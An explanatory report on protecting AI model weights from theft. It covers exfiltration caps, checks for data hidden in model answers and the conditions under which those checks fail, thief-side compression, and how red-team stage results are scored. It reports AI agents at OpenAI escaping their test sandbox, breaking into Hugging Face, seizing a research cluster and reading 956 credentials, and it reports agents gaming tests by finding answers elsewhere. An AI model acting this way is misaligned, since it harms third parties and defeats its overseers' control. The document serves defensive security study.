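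The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and government specialists, has proposed much stricter limits in a draft standard named after the highest of RAND's security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would have developers keep their most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap outgoing data, so an intruder who controlled the software inside couldn't raise the cap. Developers would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted physical media. The cap is meant to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt.

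The standard also calls for exfiltration tests, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. It doesn't yet give a figure for the cap. As a rough estimate, if a thief could shrink the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples sixteenfold, to 125 gigabytes, and the developer wanted the transfer to take a year, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobits per second. That is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem, but it would still let out more than 100,000 pages of text a day.

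Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. They largely satisfy this condition by excluding public users. The wider network around the enclaves has no outside connections, and the main intended user is a developer whose models do AI research inside the company. Even there, the cap would hamper training one model across several sites, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data between them. They acknowledge in the draft that such training may become infeasible.

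### Checking that the model wrote its own answers

A public service has to send out a lot of text, so Rinberg and colleagues try to check whether the model wrote it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. A recorded starting value, called a seed, determines the random numbers. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens. Tiny rounding differences between machines leave more than one plausible choice at only about 2 per cent of positions.

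An attacker who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and a second machine can check for those changes. In the proposed system, a gateway records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the answers and runs the model over each one in a single pass, which takes much less compute than generating the answer again. The server scores each token by how likely an uncompromised machine would have been to produce it. If a token scores badly and isn't among the model's eight most likely tokens, the server marks it as dangerous.

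The researchers then calculate the most information an attacker could send without choosing a token that the server would mark. The attacker can't send anything at a position where the server would accept only one token, but can send one bit where it would accept two. A free choice from the whole vocabulary can carry about 16 bits. Adding up the amounts for each position gives an upper limit for any method of hiding data in the choice of tokens, including methods not yet invented.

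They tested this on four openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and let each answer run to 500 tokens. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected attacker could send less than 0.5 per cent of the information they could have sent otherwise, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. If a service sent out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

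The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the paper gives two figures for the share of honest tokens marked as dangerous: below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. The higher rate would mean up to five false alarms in every 500-token answer, and the lower rate about one in every twenty such answers. The server may also mark up to another 0.5 per cent of tokens as merely suspicious. A security team couldn't investigate all of these individually, so it would have to look for users or machines with unusually many. Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how to do that.

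The company would need to check only a random sample of answers. If one answer in a hundred contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But an attacker who knew which answers the server would check could hide data only in the others. The researchers therefore assume that the sampling is secret and tamper-proof. They also assume that the verification server is honest, that the logs are complete, and that every message leaving the data centre is a reply to one that came in. A red team could test all of these assumptions, and probably should before a company relies on the 200-fold figure.

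In one part of the paper, the attacker's outside accomplice may choose the seed, but in an appendix the researchers assume that the attacker can't influence it, and warn that the protection weakens sharply otherwise. A developer would be wise to follow the appendix and not let users set seeds.

It is uncertain how well the results carry over to the largest commercial models, because all four test models are far smaller. Many services also use a small model to draft text for a larger one. The experiments didn't cover this setup, which could let more information out. The check can detect a theft but can't stop it unless the company holds back each answer until the server has approved it.

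### How far a thief could shrink the weights

Developers often shrink their models to half or a quarter of the original size to make them cheaper to run. They can't go much further, because the smaller model has to work well and quickly without any repair. A thief can shrink the model more, because the stolen copy can be slow to unpack and somewhat damaged, and the thief can repair the damage later with further training.

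Brown and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by replacing groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, rebuilding the model and training it briefly. They tested the rebuilt models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
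| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The best result came at 1.15 bits, where the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The exam score also overstates the copy's quality. On ordinary web text, the original model was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones, compared with 40 for the compressed copy.

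The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at a compression of only eleven times. But it received just 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed more repair. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They shrank Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160 and found that the weights stayed close to the originals, but they didn't test whether the model still worked. There is therefore decent evidence for compression of around fifteen times in one small model, but compression of a hundred times or more is still a conjecture.

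To estimate the effect on theft, the researchers divide the model's compressed size by the amount of hidden data the thief can receive each day. The table applies this formula to the 1.8-trillion-weight model, using the highest values they consider for the thief, who controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them.

| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
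|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

Brown and colleagues conclude that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days, which fits the row with one image. They assume 32-fold compression, which is a strong assumption because the small model had already lost eight points at 28-fold. The kind of data the service sends out matters even more than compression. A company that added audio to a text service without revisiting its limits on outgoing data could lose most of the protection that the size of the weights had given it.

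The estimate also assumes that the defender has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the thief each day. At that rate, a thief who doesn't compress the weights and needs 118 days would still succeed 89 per cent of the time, so compression hardly matters. If the daily chance were 5 per cent, the defender would almost always catch the uncompressed theft, but the compressed one would succeed about 83 per cent of the time. Compression is most useful to a thief when the defenders are fairly good. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out two effects. The chance of detection would probably rise with the amount of data sent, and compressing the weights on the victim's own servers could attract attention.

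Their results also weaken the 200-day figure from the other paper, because Rinberg and colleagues treat the weights as random data that nobody can compress. If a thief could shrink a large model sixteenfold without ruining it, the company would have about twelve and a half days to find the intruder instead of 200. The check on answers would still be worth having, since without it the same thief would need only an hour and a half.

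Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Rearranging the weights at regular intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, slowed a thief down, but a skilled one could exploit its weaknesses. The most promising defence was a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was running. The mark survived brief further training, though the researchers didn't test it against attempts to remove it. It can't stop a theft, but a company could use it to learn that one had happened and which data centre to investigate.

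### Four states of access

"The red team compromised the inference server" can describe anything from a program running on the machine to a complete copy of the model on somebody else's computer. A test report should separate four states:

| State | Evidence that the red team reached it | Defences that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the server | It ran its own program there with administrator rights | Ordinary server security; both papers assume that it has failed |
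| Reading encrypted weights | It opened or copied the files but had no key | Restrictions on who can open the files |
| Reading usable weights | It showed decrypted values from the planted model | Encryption, protected keys, and chips that hide the weights from the rest of the server |
| Removing usable weights | A readable copy reached a computer outside the company | Limits on outgoing data, and checks on the model's answers |

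On most servers today, an intruder who gains full control can probably read usable weights soon afterwards. The SL5 standard is meant to prevent this. It calls for AI chips that decrypt the weights internally, block the rest of the server from reading them, and run only code that the developer has approved. Thiergart and colleagues concede that chips on sale don't yet meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, still depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. An attacker might also be able to leak the weights by combining several approved operations. A company that claims its weights are safe even on a fully compromised server should therefore give its red team control of one and let it try to read the planted model.

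An attacker doesn't have to pass through the states in order. A thief could copy an encrypted backup and then need only the key, a case that Rinberg and colleagues exclude from their study. The key is typically 256 bits long, so even a connection of one megabit per second could carry it in less than a thousandth of a second. A strict limit around the inference servers doesn't protect backups stored elsewhere. If a red team removes an encrypted copy, the report should record that separately and state whether the team could also have reached the key.

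The amount removed also matters. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it, so a team that gets 1 per cent of the file out has shown that a route exists but hasn't stolen the model. The planted dummy, a two-terabyte file of random numbers, can't be compressed, but a thief might compress a real model of that size to 125 gigabytes. A developer that considers sixteenfold compression plausible should count the dummy as stolen once 125 gigabytes have left, and report how long that took.

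Both papers leave out other ways to lose a model. Rinberg and colleagues don't cover theft through developers' computers, signals hidden in the timing of messages, or customers who train an imitation on the model's answers. Neither paper covers someone walking out with a storage drive. If a red team fails to get the weights out through the model's answers, the company has learned nothing about these other routes.

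An intruder who controls the server may also run the model there without taking the weights, and might be able to bypass the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop this, because a few pages of answers look like any other traffic. The check on answers wouldn't flag them either, since the model did write them. The SL5 standard lists a model's outputs among the things to protect, partly because a rival could use them to train a similar model.

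This kind of misuse doesn't fit between any two of the four states, because an intruder can run a model without reading its weights. Unlike theft, it ends when the defenders remove the intruder. Testers should record it on a separate line, with how many hours the red team could use the model, how many requests the team made and whether the filters were still working.

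## Intrusions at AI developers with no reported theft of weights

An intruder can gain several things without copying any weights, including the use of a model on its owner's machines. In early 2023, a hacker read an OpenAI staff forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. In April 2026, outsiders used an Anthropic vendor's systems to access Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected companies, and used the model. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing took control of part of the company's research cloud and read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar credentials. No account of these incidents reports that weights left the company, so a scorer who counts only the theft of weights would record nothing for any of them.

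### The OpenAI staff forum

The New York Times revealed the 2023 breach in July 2024. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) cites two people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took design details from a forum where employees discussed the latest technologies. The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. In the invented exercise, the equivalent would be an attacker who never reached the research cluster.

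OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They didn't notify law enforcement either, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the hacker had no suspected ties to a foreign government.

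The absence of customer data is a fair reason not to alarm customers, but it doesn't change what the hacker learned about OpenAI's models. The hacker's lack of government ties is only slightly reassuring, since a private individual can sell what they read or post it online.

ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the breach, and that the hacker was believed to have seen no training data, algorithms or results. That belief is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details, unless the hacker read employees' explanations of the code without copying the code itself. Outsiders can't judge how useful those explanations would have been, because the accounts describe the employees' discussions only in general terms.

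### Why research secrets leave early

RAND calls this kind of knowledge *algorithmic insights*, meaning the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's earlier work on model weights to protect it. According to the report, a company generally can't isolate an insight in one file, as it can with weights, because parts of the insight are in code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. A few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is sometimes enough to pass it on.

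Suppose a researcher writes on a staff forum that reordering the training data gave the same results with 30 per cent less computing. A rival about to spend $1 billion on computing for its next model could save up to $300 million from that one sentence. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't prevent this. The thief could remember the sentence, or send out a full page of text in less than a second even at 32 kilobits per second, the rough cap worked out earlier for making a theft of compressed weights last a year.

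In the invented exercise, an analyst had time to lock the account after the red team read the planted file but before it could send the file out. Locking the account at that point would be too late to protect a research secret, because the thief has it as soon as they have read and understood it. A scorer who waits for evidence of exfiltration may therefore never find any.

A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights. The thief needs chips, data, engineers and months of training to turn it into a model, and may not be able to tell which of a hundred ideas on a forum works. Rivals also discover many of the same things independently, or hire people who already know them. But an insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on, while a stolen set of weights is one model that slowly goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide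 which insights to protect by weighing an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of guarding it.

Their report identifies 44 ways to attack insights, in nine categories, and proposes five security levels for five classes of attacker. The main defence at every level is compartmentalisation, which means limiting where a complete insight exists and who can see it. A company forum about the latest technologies does the opposite. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and controls against insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

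Many researchers would find those last restrictions intolerable, and the restrictions would probably slow the work they were meant to protect. A developer could therefore guard its weights very well while its researchers kept discussing their best ideas in a chat channel that hundreds of people can read, and its rating on RAND's older scale for weights wouldn't reflect this.

A developer can plant fake research secrets so that a red team can test how well the real ones are protected. The developer could write a memo about an invented training technique, store it with similar real memos, and count it as lost once the testers can describe the technique correctly. Planting memos in several projects would also show whether one compromised account exposes one team's work or everyone's.

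### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced that a limited number of companies would test it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, relying on an anonymous source and documents. According to Fortune (2026), one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group avoided offensive hacking tasks so that it would not be detected, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

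Anthropic told Bloomberg at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. Its August 2026 risk report appears to describe the same case. According to The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that several people working for its data-labelling vendors had used a software flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

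The press accounts and the risk report match on the model, the month and the route through a vendor. The timing also fits, since the group got in earlier in April and Bloomberg published on the 21st. The accounts differ on how the group got in. The press described a lucky guess about the model's location, while the risk report describes a flaw in a data-collection platform. Both could be true, because a person may need to know where a model is and also have access to it. The Next Web doesn't connect the contractors with the forum group, so the link is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

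If they are the same case, the claim that the group still had access when Bloomberg reported was probably soon out of date. Anthropic would have closed the route within hours of the tip, which may well have been a reporter's call.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached Anthropic's core networks. The claim about weights is easy to believe because an API key lets its holder send questions and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. The report adds that the contractors' access ran through the vendor environment, not the service that ordinary customers use.

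The contractors completed none of the invented exercise's four stages. They didn't need an engineer's laptop or the research cluster, and they never saw the planted file. Yet they had access for about two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and its blocking filters for biological weapons were off. The accounts of the risk report omit what a scorer would most want to know, which is how many requests the contractors made and what they asked for.

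The number of requests matters because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers (distillation). Anthropic's risk report counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they bring a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. Over two weeks, 10,000 transcripts is about 30 an hour, which a simple script could collect if the key had no usage limits. Nobody has suggested that these contractors collected transcripts for distillation. A tester who obtained a similar key could still report how many transcripts it would have yielded before someone noticed.

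The filters were off because of a much larger mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where paid workers rate and write conversations with its models. About 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors during that time. That person could have used the model without these filters and without breaking into anything, and a red team looking for a way to the weights would have had no reason to test this route.

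Anthropic later had another of its models search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that the gap led to little harm, although it depends on the model having identified harmful conversations that the original filters never assessed.

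Unfiltered use of a model can also substitute for stealing its weights. The same risk report concludes that several measures against illegitimate use, such as stricter checks on customers, make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. Conversely, a spy who can already question the model without filters should have less reason to risk moving two terabytes out of a data centre. A developer that records only thefts won't see that the spy has most of what they wanted.

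### OpenAI's agents and the 956 stored secrets

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents that could operate a computer and work through long tasks by themselves, and some escaped the environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the escaped agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

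On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research cloud. They also read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and login tokens) from the service that stores the company's cloud credentials. Some of these were credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. The agents also created connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

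In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that customer data, product functionality and availability were unaffected. It doesn't list weights among these, but discusses them in its account of the clean-up. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible and locked down their weights. It later moved the saved versions into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began rekeying the saved versions, which normally means re-encrypting them with new keys.

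OpenAI may have taken these steps so that nobody could casually restart a model that had behaved badly, or because it worried that the agents had obtained keys to the weights. The first explanation seems more likely, because OpenAI describes the steps only for the models involved and presents them as part of stopping those models. But neither the narrative of the attack nor the timeline covers whether an administrator of that cluster could have reached any weights, or whether any of the 956 secrets would have unlocked them.

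A company that had confirmed its weights were out of reach would usually want to say so, as Anthropic did in August. But OpenAI was writing mainly about why its agents had misbehaved, and may not have thought the question needed an answer. A scorer should enter "not stated" under theft of weights, which is a weaker claim than "none".

The agents weren't looking for weights. They were trying to solve their test problems, often by finding the answers elsewhere. The fact that they didn't steal a model is therefore no evidence that they couldn't have reached the weights. If a red team had stopped at the same point because its contract didn't mention weights, the fair score for the remaining stages would be "not tested".

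OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. According to the timeline, the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. If a thief had found readable weights by the time of the alert, copying a two-terabyte model at one gigabit per second would have taken about four and a half hours, finishing about an hour before staff began stopping the tests. OpenAI does not describe its limits on outgoing data in this part of its network, so a real theft might have been far slower.

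### What a theft-only score leaves out

| Incident | Research secrets | Credentials | Use without a copy | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Design details | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None reported | An API key | About two weeks, with biological filters off | None, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI research cloud, July 2026 | Unclear | 956 stored secrets | None reported | Not stated |

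Scoring only the last column would give these incidents the same score as three months without an incident. Counting the stages completed on the way to the weights is only slightly better. That count would include the July incident, because the agents controlled a research cluster, but it would give almost no credit for the forum and none for Mythos Preview, since neither intruder was on a path to the weights. A test needs separate flags to record those losses.

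The table has no column for harm to other companies, although Hugging Face lost private code because OpenAI failed to contain its own agents. An AI developer's test report could record such harm on a separate line.

The losses also differ in how far a defender can repair them. OpenAI could not take back what the 2023 hacker learned from the forum. Anthropic could cut off the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, but the contractors kept any answers they had saved. Stolen credentials are the easiest loss to repair, but the company has to know which ones the intruder saw and replace them before anybody uses them.

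An intrusion that takes no weights can still make a later one easier. In the July incident, one group of agents regained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service on 19 July by using key material that other agents had left behind earlier. The group ran on a different model and had not taken part in the original break-in. If Fortune's account is right, information stolen from Mercor also helped the forum group find Mythos Preview.

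OpenAI had several chances to act on the earlier stages. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led its responders to the agents' unusual activity inside the research environment, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were on the public internet again on 8 July, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

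## What stage results say about the chance of theft

Nobody has reported that the intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic took model weights, but none of them was clearly looking for weights. A developer needs to know the chance that a thief who wants the weights would get them. Complete thefts should be too rare for red teams to count, so the developer has to estimate that chance from the stages that red teams do complete.

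### Multiplying the stages

The chance of theft is the product of the stage probabilities. Each stage probability is the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier stages completes this one too. Suppose the developer in the invented exercise somehow knew all four:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.012

An attempt would then succeed 1.2 per cent of the time. The table follows 1,000 such attempts.

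| Stage completed | Stage probability | Attempts that get this far | Chance of theft from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Control a laptop | 0.8 | 800 | 1.5% |
| Reach the cluster | 0.5 | 400 | 3% |
| Read the weights | 0.3 | 120 | 10% |
| Get them out | 0.1 | 12 | 100% |

The last column measures partial progress better than 25 points per stage does. Taking over a laptop barely raises the chance of theft, while reading the weights makes theft about eight times as likely as it was at the start. But the column depends on the stages the red team didn't complete. A team that stops at the cluster gives the developer no direct evidence about the 0.3 or the 0.1 for the later stages.

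Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the chance of theft, so better email filters protect against this attacker as well as tighter limits on outgoing data do, if each halves the probability of its stage. The choice matters much more for a dishonest administrator, who starts with access to the weights and doesn't have to get past the email filters.

The 1.2 per cent is also the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the developer faced 20 independent attempts a year, each with that chance, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of losing its weights in any given year. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) treat an attack's chance of success as only one of four factors, along with the number of attackers, how often each one tries and the damage from a success.

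### What a clean record proves

Suppose the developer doesn't know the stage probabilities but has commissioned ten full tests, and no red team got the weights out. If the true chance of theft is p and the tests are independent, the chance of ten clean results is (1 − p)^10. That chance is below 5 per cent if p is above about 26 per cent, so statisticians call 26 per cent a 95 per cent upper bound on p.

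The 26 per cent figure is an upper bound, and the true chance of theft may be much lower. A developer would get ten clean results 89 per cent of the time if its true chance were 1.2 per cent, and 11 per cent of the time if it were 20 per cent, so the record alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Bringing the bound down to 1.2 per cent would take about 250 clean tests. European banks usually run one test every three years. At that pace, even ten tests would take nearly thirty years, and the network covered by the first tests would no longer exist by the end.

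Testing the last stage separately is much more efficient. Suppose the ten red teams each start with an account that can already read the weights, like the administrator's account in the four-test design, and again no team gets the weights out. The 26 per cent bound then applies to the last stage alone. If the developer knows that attackers complete the first three stages 12 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3), the bound on the whole theft is 0.12 × 0.26, or about 3 per cent. It would take about 95 full tests to get the same bound.

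That calculation depends above all on two assumptions: that the 12 per cent is exactly right, and that the granted start is realistic.

No developer would know the 12 per cent exactly. Suppose it came from 25 earlier tests in which three red teams managed to read the weights. To be 95 per cent confident in the combined result, the developer can use a stricter 97.5 per cent bound for each part. That bound is about 31 per cent both for the first three stages together and for the last one, which gives a product of just under 10 per cent. Uncertainty about the earlier stages has more than tripled the combined bound, even with 25 tests, which is far more than most companies would commission.

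Starting the red team from a granted foothold can make the estimated chance of theft too high or too low. If the team starts less prepared than a real intruder would be, its ten failures are weaker evidence that an intruder would fail than the bound implies.

The formula also assumes that the ten tests are independent. If one team tries the same method ten times and the same control blocks it each time, the developer learns little more than it did from the first attempt. Ten teams using different methods would come closer to meeting this assumption.

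### When success at one stage predicts success at the next

The product rule always holds if each probability describes the attackers who reach that stage. People misapply it by multiplying averages taken from different groups.

Suppose two kinds of attacker are equally common and there are only two stages. Skilled attackers pass each stage 90 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 10 per cent. The average pass rate at each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying the two averages gives a 25 per cent chance of completing both stages. But skilled attackers complete both 81 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 1 per cent, so the true chance is 41 per cent.

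Multiplying the average pass rates gives the wrong answer because the first stage filters out most of the unskilled attackers. Nine out of ten of those who pass it are skilled, so the group that reaches the second stage passes it 82 per cent of the time, and the chance of passing both stages is 0.5 × 0.82, or 41 per cent. The error grows as the chain gets longer. With four such stages, the averages give about 6 per cent, while the true figure is about 33 per cent.

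An assumed-breach test can easily produce this error. If the developer hires both strong and weak teams and starts them all at the second stage, it will measure 50 per cent, because it has included weak teams that mostly would never have reached that stage themselves. The same error occurs when the uncertainty is about the defender. A company with careless administrators probably has weak passwords, unread alerts and loose data limits, so an attacker who finds one should expect to find the others.

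Dependence between stages can also make theft less likely than the product of the averages. Suppose half the attackers are fast and noisy, with a 0.9 chance of getting in and a 0.1 chance of staying hidden long enough to finish. The other half are patient, with a 0.1 chance of getting in and a 0.9 chance of staying hidden. Both averages are still 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but only 9 per cent of attackers succeed.

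The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate chain for each kind of attacker and combine the results at the end, because a single chain for an average attacker does not describe any real one. A developer could have one chain for a criminal syndicate and another for a state agency, and leave blank any stage that it has tested only with a team much weaker than that attacker. This approach requires more tests.

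Murray and colleagues faced a related problem when they modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, each as a list of ATT&CK tactics that the attacker must complete in full. Attackers often repeat a tactic, and once they have found a way to move between machines, the next move is easier. The researchers therefore asked experts for one probability covering every use of a tactic. They also treat each tactic as a plain success or failure, and acknowledge that this leaves out partial exfiltration, such as the theft of a tenth of the weights. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right, since the inputs are mostly informed guesses.

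### Google DeepMind's milestone method

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the product rule to estimate how often AI models would succeed at tasks that test for dangerous abilities, which the models usually failed. An agent with a 1 in 400 chance of success has about a 78 per cent chance of failing all of 100 runs. But if the task consists of two steps that each succeed 1 time in 20, 100 runs of each step should produce about five successes per step, and multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate for the whole task.

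Using the milestone method, the researchers divided a task into milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed everything before it, and multiplied the success rates. They gave the agent a human-written solution to the earlier steps, much as a client gives a red team a laptop.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked the method on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. Most came from GAIA, a set of practical problems for AI assistants, and the researchers chose ones in which each step depended on the one before. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times and sampled each milestone 100 times, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

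The method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When any run that ended with the right answer counted as a success, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because the agents were finding routes that skipped or reordered the milestones.

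Underestimating the chance of theft is the more dangerous error for a defender. The 1.2 per cent in the example is the chance of theft through a laptop and the research cluster. If another route, through a backup stored elsewhere, independently succeeds 4 per cent of the time, a thief who tries both has about a 5 per cent chance. A developer that tested only the laptop route would underestimate the chance of theft by a factor of about four, however carefully it measured each stage. Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow as tasks become more complex, and a company's network is more complex than any of their ten tasks.

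DeepMind's fallback for agents that couldn't pass a milestone did worse. A human expert looked through the agent's suggestions for its next action and picked the first useful one. If that was suggestion number i, the researchers multiplied the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halved the estimate even when the agent's first suggestion was good, so an agent that needed no real help over ten steps would score less than 0.1 per cent. Højmark and colleagues found that the results bore little relation to the true success rates. Similarly, a scorer in a bank test can record that a red team needed two leg-ups, but shouldn't deduct a fixed amount for each and call the result a probability.

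Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the study of rare events in other fields. The milestone method already resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance of unlikely failures. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025), for example, breaks the chance that a system becomes unstable into a chain of more likely events. Each event is a stricter threshold on the same measurement, so a system can't cross the last threshold without having crossed the others. Attack milestones differ because an attacker can skip one, such as compromising a laptop, and still reach a later one.

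Researchers have since begun to apply these ideas to language models. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts subset simulation to rare failures in language-model safety, basing the intermediate events on patterns the software has learned. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a practical framework for defining rare events, estimating their probability and studying their structure, but describes the field as "still in its infancy". Neither provides a ready-made way to estimate the chance that weights will be stolen from a company. For now, the idea of nested stages is probably the most useful part of this work for a developer. Every thief of usable weights has to meet the conditions "has a complete copy outside the company" and "can read it", in either order, whereas "controls an engineer's laptop" is only one way to begin.

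### How partial completion compares with full completion

Partial scores for AI agents show why the percentage of stages completed isn't the chance of success. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a test made up of ten hacking challenges of low to moderate difficulty. In each challenge, an agent works from its own computer and tries to take full control of another to collect the final flag. The researchers used published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold.

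Each of the ten models had three runs at every challenge, with a limit of 60 steps per run. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed an average of 35 per cent of the checkpoints, and the weakest completed 5 per cent. In preliminary testing, no model had captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so reading 35 per cent as the chance of a successful attack would have greatly overstated it.

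The checkpoint scores are uncertain because one language model summarised each run and another marked it. The best pair agreed fairly well with human markers, but every pair that used one particular model for the summaries agreed with the human markers less than chance would predict. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also excluded expensive models, so their results don't show what the strongest attackers could do, even that spring.

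The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested stronger models. Taking over AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The April results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

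| Model | Reported | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

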